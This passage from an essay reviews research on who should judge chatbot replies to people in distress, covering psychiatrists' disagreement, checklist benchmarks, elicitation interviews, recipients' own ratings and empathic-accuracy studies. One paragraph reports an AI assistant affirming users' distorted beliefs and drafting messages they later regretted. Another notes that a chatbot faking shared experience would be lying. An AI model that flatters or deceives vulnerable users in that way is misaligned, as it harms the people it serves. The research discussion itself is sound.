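| Reflecting back what the person said | 10.8% | 11.3% |
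| Advice with permission | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Advice without permission | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| All discouraged types, including advice without permission | 21.6% | 21.3% |

Welivita and Pu report that counsellors reflected more than peers, but reflections were not a larger share of counsellors' sentences. Counsellors also used the types of response that a counselling code discourages as often as peers did. They were more likely to have permission before giving advice, but still gave 77% of their advice without it, compared with 93% for peers. By the code's standards, the peers were warmer and less informative but not clearly worse.

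The coders found the work difficult. At first, two counsellors agreed on which of 15 labels to give a sentence only 41% of the time. Agreement rose later mainly because a third counsellor saw the two conflicting labels and usually picked one of them. The original code also had no label for talking about oneself, so the researchers added one. A peer who tells the woman in the relapse example "I drank at eleven months too" offers something most counsellors can't, but the code doesn't count this in the peer's favour.

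### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Hiring clinicians gives a developer a consistent standard only if clinicians largely share one. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this by having three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together practising with the scales and discussing their differences. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

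The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores would raise these values only to between 0.223 and 0.556. Krippendorff's alpha across all the ratings was 0.147, only slightly higher than among Giorgi and colleagues' crowd workers, though the tasks were very different.

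Jafari and colleagues say that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The average for hallucinations was very slightly higher than for suicidal thoughts. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest on a five-point scale.

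In interviews afterward, the psychiatrists described different outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly content with any that could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances, and wanted the chatbot to state its limits because it has so little information about either. In the relapse example, A would probably pass both replies, B would mark down the list of services, and C would fault both for not mentioning that they came from an AI.

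These outlooks strongly affected the scores. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for limits, because hardly any reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, and an average of 3 would represent neither view. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) adds that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, who also split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The article gives no figures for the split, but the poll suggests that the three psychiatrists were not unusual.

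Some of this disagreement would matter less if raters chose between two replies, because a psychiatrist who scores everything one point lower will still pick the same one. The intraclass correlation also falls when the replies are similar, and most of these were probably fairly safe. C's average for severity of harm was 4.73, on a scale where 5 means no foreseeable harm, according to the paper's appendix. By that scale, C thought the replies safer than the other two did and still found them inadequate. Jafari and colleagues instead take the score to mean that C saw the most danger.

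Psychiatrists also have trouble detecting the hidden risks that are the strongest reason to use them as judges. One of the three said that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide, and the paper cites a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment was only slightly better than chance. Those figures come from work with patients whom clinicians could meet and question, whereas a rater has only a few lines of text.

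### Why narrower questions bring agreement

Clinicians agree much more when they have less to decide. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots handle suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of its 718 conversations. Each conversation has its own checklist, and the checklists contain 6,901 items in total. One item might be whether the reply gives a crisis line number. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and the clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added many more.

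Three licensed clinicians applied the checklists to replies in 75 of the conversations and agreed reasonably well, with a pairwise kappa of 0.640. They also gave broader ratings to replies from the same conversations, with almost no agreement. Kappa was about 0.03 for whether a reply was safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and about 0.05 for whether they would send it. Rein and colleagues dropped these broader ratings from their results.

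The figures for each kind of item help to explain why.

| What the items cover | Clinicians gave the same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that the chatbot is not a clinician | 92.8% | 0.27 |
| Giving suitable crisis resources | 89.5% | 0.77 |
| Not moralising | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Not suggesting anything harmful | 84.4% | 0.39 |
| Calming the situation | 80.9% | 0.61 |
| Compassion | 79.7% | 0.46 |
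| Recognising the distress | 75.1% | 0.33 |

Clinicians agreed most often when they only had to find something in the text, such as a phone number. They agreed less about whether a reply had done something well enough. For example, one item required a reply to identify a possible suicide attempt, but the instructions did not specify whether the reply had to mention it explicitly. Some clinicians might require that, while others might accept a reply that acted on the danger without naming it. A checklist settles in advance most questions about what matters, how much it matters and who is likely to be reading. Clinicians who judge a whole reply without one must each decide these things themselves, which leaves far more room for disagreement.

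Kappa is low in the first row because only about 5% of replies met those items, which makes chance agreement very high. The overall kappa of 0.640 somewhat overstates agreement because it pools items that almost every reply met and items that almost none did. The average of the seven kappas is only 0.434.

Jafari's psychiatrists agreed least about whether a chatbot had made its limits clear. The clinicians here agreed on nearly 93% of items about almost the same thing, because they only had to say whether the disclaimer was there. The clinician who wrote the checklist had already decided that it should be, and had given the item a weight. The disagreement over values remains in the choice of items, where the agreement figures don't measure it.

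A person comforted by a chatbot's reply may not know that it left out a step, but a checklist can still catch the omission. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a chatbot fully recognised the crisis, its final reply left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. Most of these omissions were partial. Of the 200 such conversations the researchers examined, 94.5% offered some route to human help, though it was often too general. These omissions are a good reason to have clinicians write the checklist items about danger, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone which of two safe replies is kinder.

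### What the recipient would say

This agreement doesn't show that a reply met the recipient's standards, because the conversations in *DistressBench* were invented and there was no recipient to ask. Checklist scores were only loosely related even to the clinicians' own overall opinions. Replies that a clinician would have sent met 66.5% of the items on average, compared with 58.2% for replies they would not have sent.

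Length is one reason a reply's checklist score could differ from its value to the recipient. In *DistressBench*, longer replies to the same message tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.43. The top-scoring model's replies had a median length of 747 words, more than twice the typical length for the models tested. Some of the extra length is useful, because a safety plan takes space. But the professionals in Singapore complained that long messages could overwhelm a distressed client. If the woman in the relapse example received 747 words at one in the morning, she might close the chat before reading as far as the crisis line, even if three clinicians agreed on every item in the reply.

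Clinicians also have to guess who is reading. Psychiatrist B told Jafari and colleagues that rating meant picturing the recipient, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Medical training does not remove the hot–cold empathy gap, and a psychiatrist who has never relapsed has no memory of relapse to draw on.

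## The case for prompting experience in any rater, or asking the recipient

Some critics of screening argue that experience can affect a label only if it is in the rater's mind at the time. A peer supporter who relapsed ten years ago may be no more likely to be thinking about relapse when they start rating than a psychiatrist who has never relapsed. These critics therefore want developers to use elicitation with whomever they hire. Others argue that no rater's past experience can replace the answer of the person who received the reply.

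### An interview before the labelling

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested screening and elicitation in the same experiment. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada through Prolific and had each label ten short posts from a set of 30. The posts concerned immigration, religion and gender, not distress. All were synthetic and deliberately ambiguous, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." The researchers kept only posts that someone with experience of the group in question might read differently from other people.

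Half of the raters had relevant experience according to Prolific's screening questions. Depending on the topic, they had migrated, belonged to a minority religion, or were female, non-binary or not heterosexual. In each half, 30 raters began with an elicitation procedure called AXLE and 22 did not. AXLE has five steps:

1. The rater describes their connection to the topic and how long they have had it.
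2. The rater reads a short scene on the same theme as the posts. For immigration, it is a heated town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants.
3. A language model asks about the rater's own life, one question at a time, for up to five turns. Its instructions list seven areas to explore, including class, language, disability and closeness to the people most affected, but tell it never to name them. If an answer has 12 words or fewer, it asks for a specific memory before moving on.
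4. A language model turns the conversation into a first-person account of at least 120 words, keeping the rater's own phrases where possible, and the rater reviews it.
5. The rater labels the posts, with the account available in a panel on the screen.

The control group skipped the scene, the interview and the account, and described their connection to the topic only after labelling. Everyone scored each post from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful) and explained the score in at least 50 words. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant they felt their identity or experience was to the post.

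| Raters | AXLE | Felt relevance | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With screened experience | Yes | 3.51 | 3.16 |
| With screened experience | No | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Without it | Yes | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Without it | No | 2.68 | 2.68 |

Overall, raters with screened experience rated the posts as more relevant than the others did (3.38 against 2.97), but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = .61). AXLE raised relevance ratings from 2.94 to 3.35 and harm ratings from 2.78 to 3.12. It had a larger effect on raters without the screened experience. After the interview, they found the posts about as relevant as experienced raters who had not been interviewed did. Munir and colleagues conclude that a person's background is less like a fixed attribute than a state that the task can activate. The drug stigma study by Giorgi and colleagues suggests otherwise, since raters with recent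 drug use gave different labels without any interview.

The raters' explanations suggest how AXLE worked. Munir and colleagues coded 240 explanations from 24 raters. About 51% of explanations from AXLE raters drew on the rater's own experiences, group membership or familiarity with that kind of talk, compared with 21% in the control group. Raters without the screened experience often drew on something the screening had not asked about. On the gender posts, for example, some cited their class and the region where they grew up. A similar interview about relapse might lead someone who has never had a drinking problem to remember going back to cigarettes. That memory could help them recognise the woman's shame, but not the danger of suddenly stopping drinking.

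### How much the experiment supports

The experiment does not rule out an effect of screening on labels. In the published averages, raters screened for experience scored harm about 0.13 points higher than the others. With only 52 people in each group, a rough calculation suggests the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, a range that includes AXLE's effect of 0.34. The screening was also coarse, with one broad criterion for each topic.

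The higher scores after AXLE could have causes other than remembered experience. Munir and colleagues accept that raters who know a study is about lived experience may report more relevance because they think the researchers want it. The same pressure could raise harm scores. Munir and colleagues argue against this explanation because raters who had picked up the expected answer would have agreed more, and these raters agreed less. Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.111 to 0.066, and entropy, which measures how evenly the labels spread over the five options, rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits, with a maximum of 2.32. But labels would also spread out if some raters went along with the researchers and others did not. And on the immigration posts, which more than half of the raters labelled, alpha rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096.

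The scene that raters read before the interview may also have caused the difference, because the control group never saw it. Harm scores rose most on the religion posts, from 2.53 to 3.33, and the scene for those raters described a hostile campaign against a bakery that had celebrated a minority holiday. The average barely changed on the posts about gender alone, where the scene gave both sides of a campus argument. The scenes themselves could explain this pattern, though each comparison rests on six posts and 24 raters.

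AXLE also often failed to keep raters thinking about their own experience. Of the sampled explanations from AXLE raters, 44% had no detectable connection to the rater's account, and these drew on personal experience about as often as the control group's explanations did. Two of the 12 sampled AXLE raters each ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. Five of the 12 accounts contained something the rater's conversation did not support. When raters judge replies to people in distress, an account that attributes to them a feeling they never had could make projection worse.

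Munir and colleagues regard lower agreement as a success because they think an ambiguous post can have several valid readings and a dataset should preserve them. But a standard reward model gives each reply one score, so labels that move in opposite directions largely cancel out. On the gender posts, AXLE raised felt relevance from 2.54 to 3.28 and spread the labels out, but left average harm almost unchanged. A developer who averaged those labels would have paid for a median session of 51 minutes instead of 44 and got nearly the same training signal.

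In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to reflect before and during labelling, a method they call reflexive annotating. The workers noted how their ethnicity, gender and ability had affected their lives, then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. Afterwards they highlighted the passages that had influenced them and tagged each with the relevant part of their identity. One worker rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. Other workers wrote almost nothing, and some found the memories painful. The study shows that reflection can change a judgment, but it had no control group, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

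Neither study measured accuracy. Munir and colleagues did not ask the people a post might hurt whether the interviewed raters had read it correctly, and a higher harm score is not necessarily more accurate. Prompting can also bring back only what a rater still remembers. On Loewenstein's account, a rater may remember the events of an old relapse better than the craving.

### Outsiders' labels and the person's own

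The argument for asking the recipient starts from evidence that outsiders often misread people. Most of this evidence is about identifying what a writer felt, which a rater has to do before judging a reply. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 American social media users supplied 729 of their own posts and labelled the emotions each one expressed, using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

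Li and colleagues scored the outsiders with F1, which combines the share of their labels that the writer had also chosen with the share of the writer's labels that they found. A perfect score is 1. Outsiders who shared the writer's demographics scored 0.32 and the others 0.28, so a similar background helped only a little. Five language models, all now old, scored 0.40 between them. The models had no life history, so their score counts against the idea that a rater needs one to recognise an emotion in text.

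Outsiders can also agree with one another while misreading the writer. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, asked people in the UK and Ireland to recall an event that made them feel a particular emotion and supply a post they had written about it. Three readers labelled each of the 1,440 posts. The average F1 was 0.57 between two readers but 0.47 between a reader and the writer. Taking the readers' majority vote raised agreement with the writer only to 0.48, so hiring more raters would have added little.

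The readers often didn't know what had happened. Each described the event they thought lay behind the post, and Bagdon and colleagues compared these descriptions with the author's. F1 was 0.34 where the descriptions were least like the author's and 0.61 where they were most like it. The readers' descriptions resembled one another more than the author's, so the readers often made the same wrong guess. In the relapse example, three raters might all assume that the woman drank at a party, when she drank alone after a funeral, and agree on a reply that missed the reason for her distress.

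Writers' own labels are not perfect either. Li and colleagues found posts labelled "neutral" that contained clear emotional language, but they couldn't check what the writers had felt. Participants in Bagdon and colleagues' study were recalling past events, and in about 10% of posts they reported expressing a different main emotion from the one they had felt. Identifying someone's feelings is also a different task from judging a reply to that person.

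Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, come closer to that task. In one of their datasets, people who had written about a personal problem rated how well a reply supported them. Kumar and colleagues could compare these ratings with outsiders' on six of the nine questions. Crowd workers agreed with the recipients at a median kappa of 0.33, and communication experts at only 0.11. Yet the experts agreed well with one another on the full set of questions, with an average kappa of 0.60, so they shared a standard that differed from the recipients'.

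Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowd workers may both have scored generously out of politeness, which would make them look more alike than they were. Their kappa statistic also falls when one group scores everything lower, so part of the experts' poor result may reflect stricter scoring. Most datasets lack the participants' own ratings, so they don't allow this comparison. Of those covered in *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023), 30 used outside annotators and 13 used the participants' own ratings.

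### Asking compared with imagining

Telling raters to put themselves in the user's place would be much cheaper than asking users. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested this kind of instruction in 25 experiments, with tasks ranging from reading emotions in faces to predicting a partner's opinions. The instruction did not consistently improve accuracy, and across all the experiments it made people slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a separate survey, about two-thirds of people expected it to improve accuracy.

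The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. It involved about a hundred couples, together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree or disagree with 20 statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

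| Preparation | Exact predictions, out of 20 | Number they thought were exact |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The people who had asked did best but were hardly more confident than the rest. If the same is true of raters, a developer could not find the accurate ones by asking how sure they were.

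The advantage of asking is not very surprising, because the partners had discussed the same statements they then had to predict. Those who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. Eyal and colleagues point out that the statements were unrelated by design, and that insight carries over only where one answer helps to predict another. Recipients' ratings have the same limit. If the woman in the relapse example says that the warm reply helped, the developer learns about that reply on that night. Whether her rating helps to predict the next person's depends on how much the two people have in common.

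The experiments do not directly refute elicitation, because AXLE asks raters to remember their own lives, whereas Eyal and colleagues asked people to imagine someone else's. But neither approach gives the rater any new information about the recipient.

### Obstacles to asking

Researchers can collect ratings from users in ordinary conditions. For *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office and other information workers held 695 conversations with chatbots and rated how empathetic each reply was. A single poor reply substantially lowered the rating of the whole conversation. The users' explanations also drew on expectations that did not appear in the text, so an outside rater could not have known about them. Suh and colleagues call feedback from the person in the conversation the ideal but acknowledge that it is hard to collect, and it is harder to collect when that person is in distress.

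Consent is one difficulty. To use the woman's rating, a company would need her permission to keep a message about her relapse, and at one in the morning she may be in no condition to weigh the request. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension, BITE, that asked for permission in stages. It asked eight people to rate chatbot conversations, then asked again when a related email arrived, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Their browsing history from the time in between stayed on their own computers until that second request, when BITE asked them to share it. Three of the eight still wanted finer control over what they shared, although 69% of the conversations BITE captured were about homework.

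Many recipients will never answer a follow-up request. BITE captured 182 conversations over two weeks but got a second rating for only 71 of them, or 39%, from paid volunteers. At that response rate, if 80% of those who answer approve of a reply, the true approval rate could be anywhere from 31% to 92%. The people who don't answer may well differ from those who do, because they would include people who closed the chat in disgust and people who came to harm. Developers also get no automatic notice of a relapse, so they wouldn't know when to ask again.

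The answer depends on when the recipient is asked. In the BITE study, participants gave their second ratings about 44 hours after the first, on average. Their trust in the chatbot's reply changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy the chatbot had described, then learned that it had been repealed. Trust was the only one of five measures to show a statistically significant change, and only narrowly (p = .045), so the size of the shift is uncertain. But a company that asked only once, straight after the chat, would have missed all of these changes.

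However, a later rating is not necessarily the right one. A week after her relapse, the woman is in the cold state too. She knows more about what the reply led to than she did when she first rated it, but less about how it felt. Gebreegziabher and colleagues do not decide which rating is correct, and a developer who collected both would have to choose how much weight to give each.

Some users never come to regret responses they approved of, even when they should. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with an AI assistant, found users who sent messages the assistant had drafted for them in personal relationships and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". It also found users who accepted distorted beliefs the assistant had supported and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users kept their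 beliefs. The analysis could detect only regret expressed in the same conversation, so some may have changed their minds later. But a follow-up survey would count anyone who hadn't as satisfied.

Recipients' ratings may also not reflect what helps them. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) studied chatbots that coached people to exercise. Some participants gave their highest empathy rating to the chatbot designed to show none. The researchers concluded that users benefited from greater empathy even when they struggled to tell the chatbots apart.

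The most direct way to collect recipients' preferences is to show users two replies and record which one they click. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that users have no incentive to choose carefully, and proposes a statistical method for filtering out low-quality choices. With people in crisis, this filter could discard clicks that look careless but come from panic. Showing two replies to a person in danger might also expose them to a harmful one, so someone else would have to judge both replies first.

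## Does shared experience help a rater read another person's feelings?

Recipients are hard to ask, so most ratings will still come from people who have to guess what a recipient felt. In all four experiments in *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020), observers who had been through something similar tended to be less accurate at reading another person's emotions. The researchers had expected them to be more accurate. So did most of the Americans they asked in two of the experiments, where 77% and 81% said that people read someone's emotions more accurately if they have had a similar experience.

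### How researchers measure accuracy

Empathic accuracy is the ability to infer what another person is thinking and feeling as it changes from moment to moment. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* describes the method that Ickes and colleagues developed in the early 1990s to measure it. A person reports what they were thinking and feeling at a particular moment, an observer guesses, and the observer's score depends on how closely the guess matches the report.

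Many later studies use numbers instead. Someone tells a true story on video and rates how strongly they felt each of several emotions. Observers watch the video and fill in the same scales on the speaker's behalf, and the researchers compare the two sets of ratings. One way is to add up the gaps:

error = |observer's anger − speaker's anger| + |observer's fear − speaker's fear| + …

The other method is to correlate the two sets of ratings, which ignores whether a rater scores everything too high or too low. In an invented case, the woman in the relapse example rates her shame 6, her fear 4 and her anger 2. Guesses of 4, 2 and 0 have a total error of 6 but a correlation of 1, while guesses of 4, 5 and 3 have a smaller total error, 4, but a correlation of only 0.5.

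Both methods use the speaker's own ratings as the correct answer. Israelashvili and colleagues accept that speakers may misjudge their own emotions, but suggest that a person's own account may matter more than an outside criterion.

### Four experiments on similar experience

In the first experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned $1 for watching women in their early twenties talk for two or three minutes about something upsetting, such as signs that a partner was cheating or a fight with a parent. The researchers told half the workers to imagine how the speaker felt, and half to imagine how they would feel in her place. The workers rated the speaker on ten emotions from 0 to 6, then said how familiar the experience was to them, counting things that had happened to people they knew. The speakers rated themselves about a year after filming, except for one, so the researchers dropped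 her video.

Among workers who imagined the speaker's feelings, those who found the experiences more familiar were less accurate, but familiarity made no difference for workers who imagined their own feelings.

The second experiment repeated this with a replacement video about the stigma of mental illness, and found the same split. Workers also rated how they themselves would feel in each situation, either before or after they rated the speaker. Those who rated themselves first thought the speaker's emotions were more intense, and they were less accurate, by 1.3 points on an average error of about 19. Elicitation could reduce accuracy in the same way. AXLE, the interview procedure that Munir and colleagues tested, also has raters think about their own lives first, and it also raised their scores.

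For the third and fourth experiments, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans. They used four new videos, on subjects such as a parent's illness and a bad internship, and the speakers rated themselves immediately after telling their stories. The familiarity question now covered only first-hand experience, and a third group of workers got no instructions about whose feelings to imagine. The researchers predicted that experience would reduce accuracy most among workers who imagined the speaker's feelings. Instead, it was associated with lower accuracy in all three groups.

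| Experiment | Workers analysed | Registered in advance | Effect of similar experience on accuracy (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 | No | −0.45, only when imagining the speaker's feelings |
| 2 | 201 | No | −0.49, only when imagining the speaker's feelings |
| 3 | 207 | Yes | −0.43 |
| 4 | 187 | Yes | −0.32 |

A β of −0.45 means that a worker one standard deviation above average in similar experience was 0.45 standard deviations below average in accuracy. Pooling all the groups gave −0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to −0.26. In the fourth experiment, an effect of that size would add about two points to an average error of 18, or about a fifth of a point for each of the ten emotions. An experienced observer would therefore be only slightly less accurate about what the speaker felt.

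Israelashvili and colleagues also used the fourth experiment to look for a reason. After each video, workers reported how distressed (uneasy, upset, overwhelmed) and how concerned (sympathetic, compassionate, moved) they felt. Those with similar experience felt more of both. Distress was associated with lower accuracy and concern with slightly higher accuracy. The overall effect of similar experience on accuracy was −0.32, made up of −0.19 through distress, +0.06 through concern and −0.19 that neither explains. The researchers conclude that similar experience can help people who manage not to relive their distress. By their figures, though, removing the distress would still leave an effect of −0.13.

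### Could it be the way people use the scales?

None of these experiments assigned people to have an experience, so something else about the experienced workers could explain the result. For example, workers who habitually pick high numbers would report more familiarity and more distress, and they would also overshoot on emotions that the speaker barely felt. The main analyses can't rule this out, because each worker had one average for familiarity and one for accuracy. A better test would check whether the same person did worse on stories that resembled their own life. But a habit of picking high numbers should have mattered under both sets of instructions in the first two experiments, and it didn't.

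A later study measured accuracy by correlation, which does not change when a rater scores high overall. In *Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding* (2022), young women watched one speaker tell an emotional story, then watched it again while moving a slider to show how the speaker felt. The researchers correlated each woman's ratings with the speaker's own, second by second. The 31 women who reported a similar experience were less accurate than the 41 who did not (p = .023).

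Women with similar experience also got about three fewer of the story's 66 facts right when they retold it (p = .042). The researchers suggest that a listener's own memory may compete with the story. The difference in reading emotions was largest among women who said they usually pay close attention to the present moment, so choosing attentive raters might not remove it. The evidence is modest because the study had only one speaker, the women reported their own experience after hearing her, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Still, it makes scale habits a less likely explanation for the results of the four earlier experiments.

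### Seeming to understand

Sara Hodges and colleagues studied a much closer match of experience in 2010. Their observers were 20 women who had just had their first child, 20 who were pregnant with their first and 20 who had never been mothers. All watched videos of new mothers. Observers who had given birth felt more concern for the speakers and said they understood them better, but they were hardly any more accurate. They did better only than women who had never been pregnant, and only at guessing stereotypical attitudes, not a speaker's individual thoughts. Israelashvili and colleagues point out that the study was small.

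Knowing the stereotype may be enough to get that advantage. Lewis, Hodges and colleagues, in *Reading Between the Minds*, had 161 people infer what new mothers were thinking. Guesses that fitted the stereotype of a new mother were more accurate, particularly when the mother's actual thought was stereotypical too. A rater who has never had a drink can likewise guess that somebody who relapses after eleven months feels ashamed. Thoughts particular to one person are harder to guess, and participants who were new mothers themselves had no advantage in guessing them.

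The speakers in the 2010 study also judged how well the observers understood them. Their judgments seemed to depend on whether they knew that an observer had been through the same thing. Shared experience may therefore make someone feel understood even when it does not make the listener more accurate. This helps a peer supporter, whose client knows their history, but not an annotator, who never meets the recipient. The chatbot would be lying if it claimed a shared experience, such as a relapse, to make the recipient feel understood.

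### When a memory helps

An invented calculation shows how experience could help one rater and mislead another. Suppose that a rater's estimate of the recipient's shame combines what the text conveys with the rater's own memory:

estimate = (1 − w) × text + w × memory

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the rater relies on memory. The woman's shame is 8 out of 10, her message conveys 7, and w is 0.4.

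| Rater's remembered shame | Estimate | Distance from 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (w = 0) | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 7.8 | 0.2 |

Memory helps a rater only when the rater's past resembles the recipient's. With these numbers, remembered shame above 7 makes the estimate more accurate than the text alone, and anything below 7 makes it less accurate. Hiring one rater of each kind doesn't help, because their average estimate is 6.6, which is further from the truth than the text alone. The rater who remembers a 3 may not have had a milder relapse. On Loewenstein's account of forgetting, the shame could have been an 8 at the time and faded in memory since. Work by Ruttan and colleagues suggests that such a rater would also be harsher on the woman, but that is a separate matter.

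Raters without the experience don't automatically set w to zero. Van Boven and colleagues asked 139 students to imagine the feelings of either a man treated for testicular cancer or a woman whose son nearly died at birth. Even students whose sex ruled out having the experience themselves said they had mentally traded places with the person. About half of the students listed a "similar" experience of their own, including a cheating boyfriend, a serious flu and an unfair grade. If people understand similarity this loosely, a screening question such as "Have you been through something like this?" would admit raters with very different experiences.

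How much raters should rely on their own experience depends on how similar the other person is to them. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. 63% relied too heavily on their own attitudes when predicting those of consumers, compared with 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses. Overall, 65% would have been more accurate if they had given their own views more weight, partly because they made poor use of what else they knew. Judging others by one's own views is therefore reasonable between people who are alike. However, consumer attitudes are more stable than a feeling such as shame, and two people who have both relapsed may have little else in common.

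People also rely more or less on their own feelings for reasons unrelated to the feeling being judged. In an experiment that Van Boven and colleagues describe, people ate salty snacks with or without water, then judged how much thirst would bother some lost hikers. When the hikers shared their politics, 71% of the thirsty participants and 20% of those given water thought thirst would bother the hikers more. When the hikers had different politics, the figures were 37% and 25%. Participants projected their thirst more onto hikers who seemed like them, even though political views don't affect thirst. Telling raters that they were chosen because they are like the users might have the same effect.

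### Evidence in favour of shared experience

Being in the same situation at the same time does seem to help. For *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017) had people predict a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures. Those who could see the pictures were substantially more accurate than those who could see the stranger's face. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Understanding Other People Requires ‘Being’ Them, Not Reading Them* (2017), people who saw both did no better than people who saw only the picture.

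By this calculation, relying on their own reactions helped the observers because those reactions were fresh and close to the stranger's. A rater with an old memory of a different relapse has neither advantage. The result supports recruiting people whose experience is current, and it fits the hot–cold empathy gap, but a developer could not reasonably ask people to rate replies during a relapse.

People who have felt an emotion strongly may also find it easier to recognise. *Associations between Feeling and Judging the Emotions of Happiness and Fear*, a large field experiment, found that people who reported very weak experiences of fear or happiness were less accurate at recognising that emotion in faces. This supports the idea that observers draw on their own feelings, but it concerns emotions in general rather than particular events such as relapse, and nearly everyone has felt shame, including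 people who have never relapsed.

*Victims of Bullying* (Franzen, de Jong and colleagues, 2021) found no significant difference between 20 adolescents who had been bullied and 20 who had not in how closely their ratings matched the speakers' own. The average correlations were 0.16 and 0.11. For videos about bad experiences, both groups averaged slightly below zero, so neither could follow the speakers' feelings and the test was unlikely to show a difference between them. The example topics, such as the end of a relationship and a friend's death, were not about bullying either, so the study is weak evidence on whether victims would recognise what another victim feels.

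### From videos to chatbot replies

Not seeing the writer's face may handicap a rater less than it seems. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009) let observers see a speaker, hear them, or both, and concluded that the words were especially important for accuracy. The amount of text probably matters more than the missing face. The observers in these studies had minutes of detail, whereas the woman in the relapse example might write two lines. The less a message conveys, the more a rater has to fill in. A good memory of relapse could then help more than it did in the experiments, though a misleading one would also do more harm.

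In the 2022 study, observers judged how the speaker felt while telling her story, which could be long after the events. Observers who had lived through something similar might have rated how the events themselves felt. That mistake would make shared experience look less helpful in the study, but it would matter much less with a user who writes to a chatbot on the night she drinks, because she is writing so close to the events.

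Most of the events were also milder than the ones that worry developers. A bad internship, for example, is much less serious than suicidal thoughts. The 2022 study excluded women with a history of serious psychiatric conditions or recent drug use, who are among the people a developer would want to recruit. More serious experiences could make raters more distressed and less accurate, or they could give raters knowledge that milder experiences don't. We can't tell from the experiments which effect would be larger.

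The observers also weren't trained peer supporters. A supporter who has sat with many people after a relapse knows that others' relapses differ from their own, which should lower w, and may have learned to listen without reliving the worst of their own. The distress finding gives some reason to hope that such training would help. But people don't always apply what they learn about others' reactions to new situations. Van Boven and colleagues had buyers make offers to owners of small items such as mugs, and over four rounds the buyers learned to offer more. When the item changed, their first offers were too low again. Similarly, a peer supporter who has learned from clients face to face might have to relearn what helps in a text reply.

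Reading a person's feelings is also only part of judging a reply to them. Israelashvili and Fischer (2022), in *Recognition of Emotion from Verbal and Nonverbal Expressions*, had 106 people listen to emotional stories, identify the speakers' feelings and write them messages of support. They report preliminary evidence that people who read emotions better also write in language closer to the speaker's. This suggests some connection between accuracy and support, but similar wording doesn't necessarily make a message helpful.

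A rater who misjudges the woman's shame may still choose the right reply. Suppose raters pick the warm reply whenever they put her shame above 5. The raters who estimated it at 5.4 and 7.8 would then choose the same reply, and the error would not show up in the training data. If the cut-off were 6, they would choose different replies. Even a rater who knew her shame was exactly 8 would have to decide whether she needed comfort or the clinic's phone number.

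## Do people who have recovered judge those still struggling more harshly?

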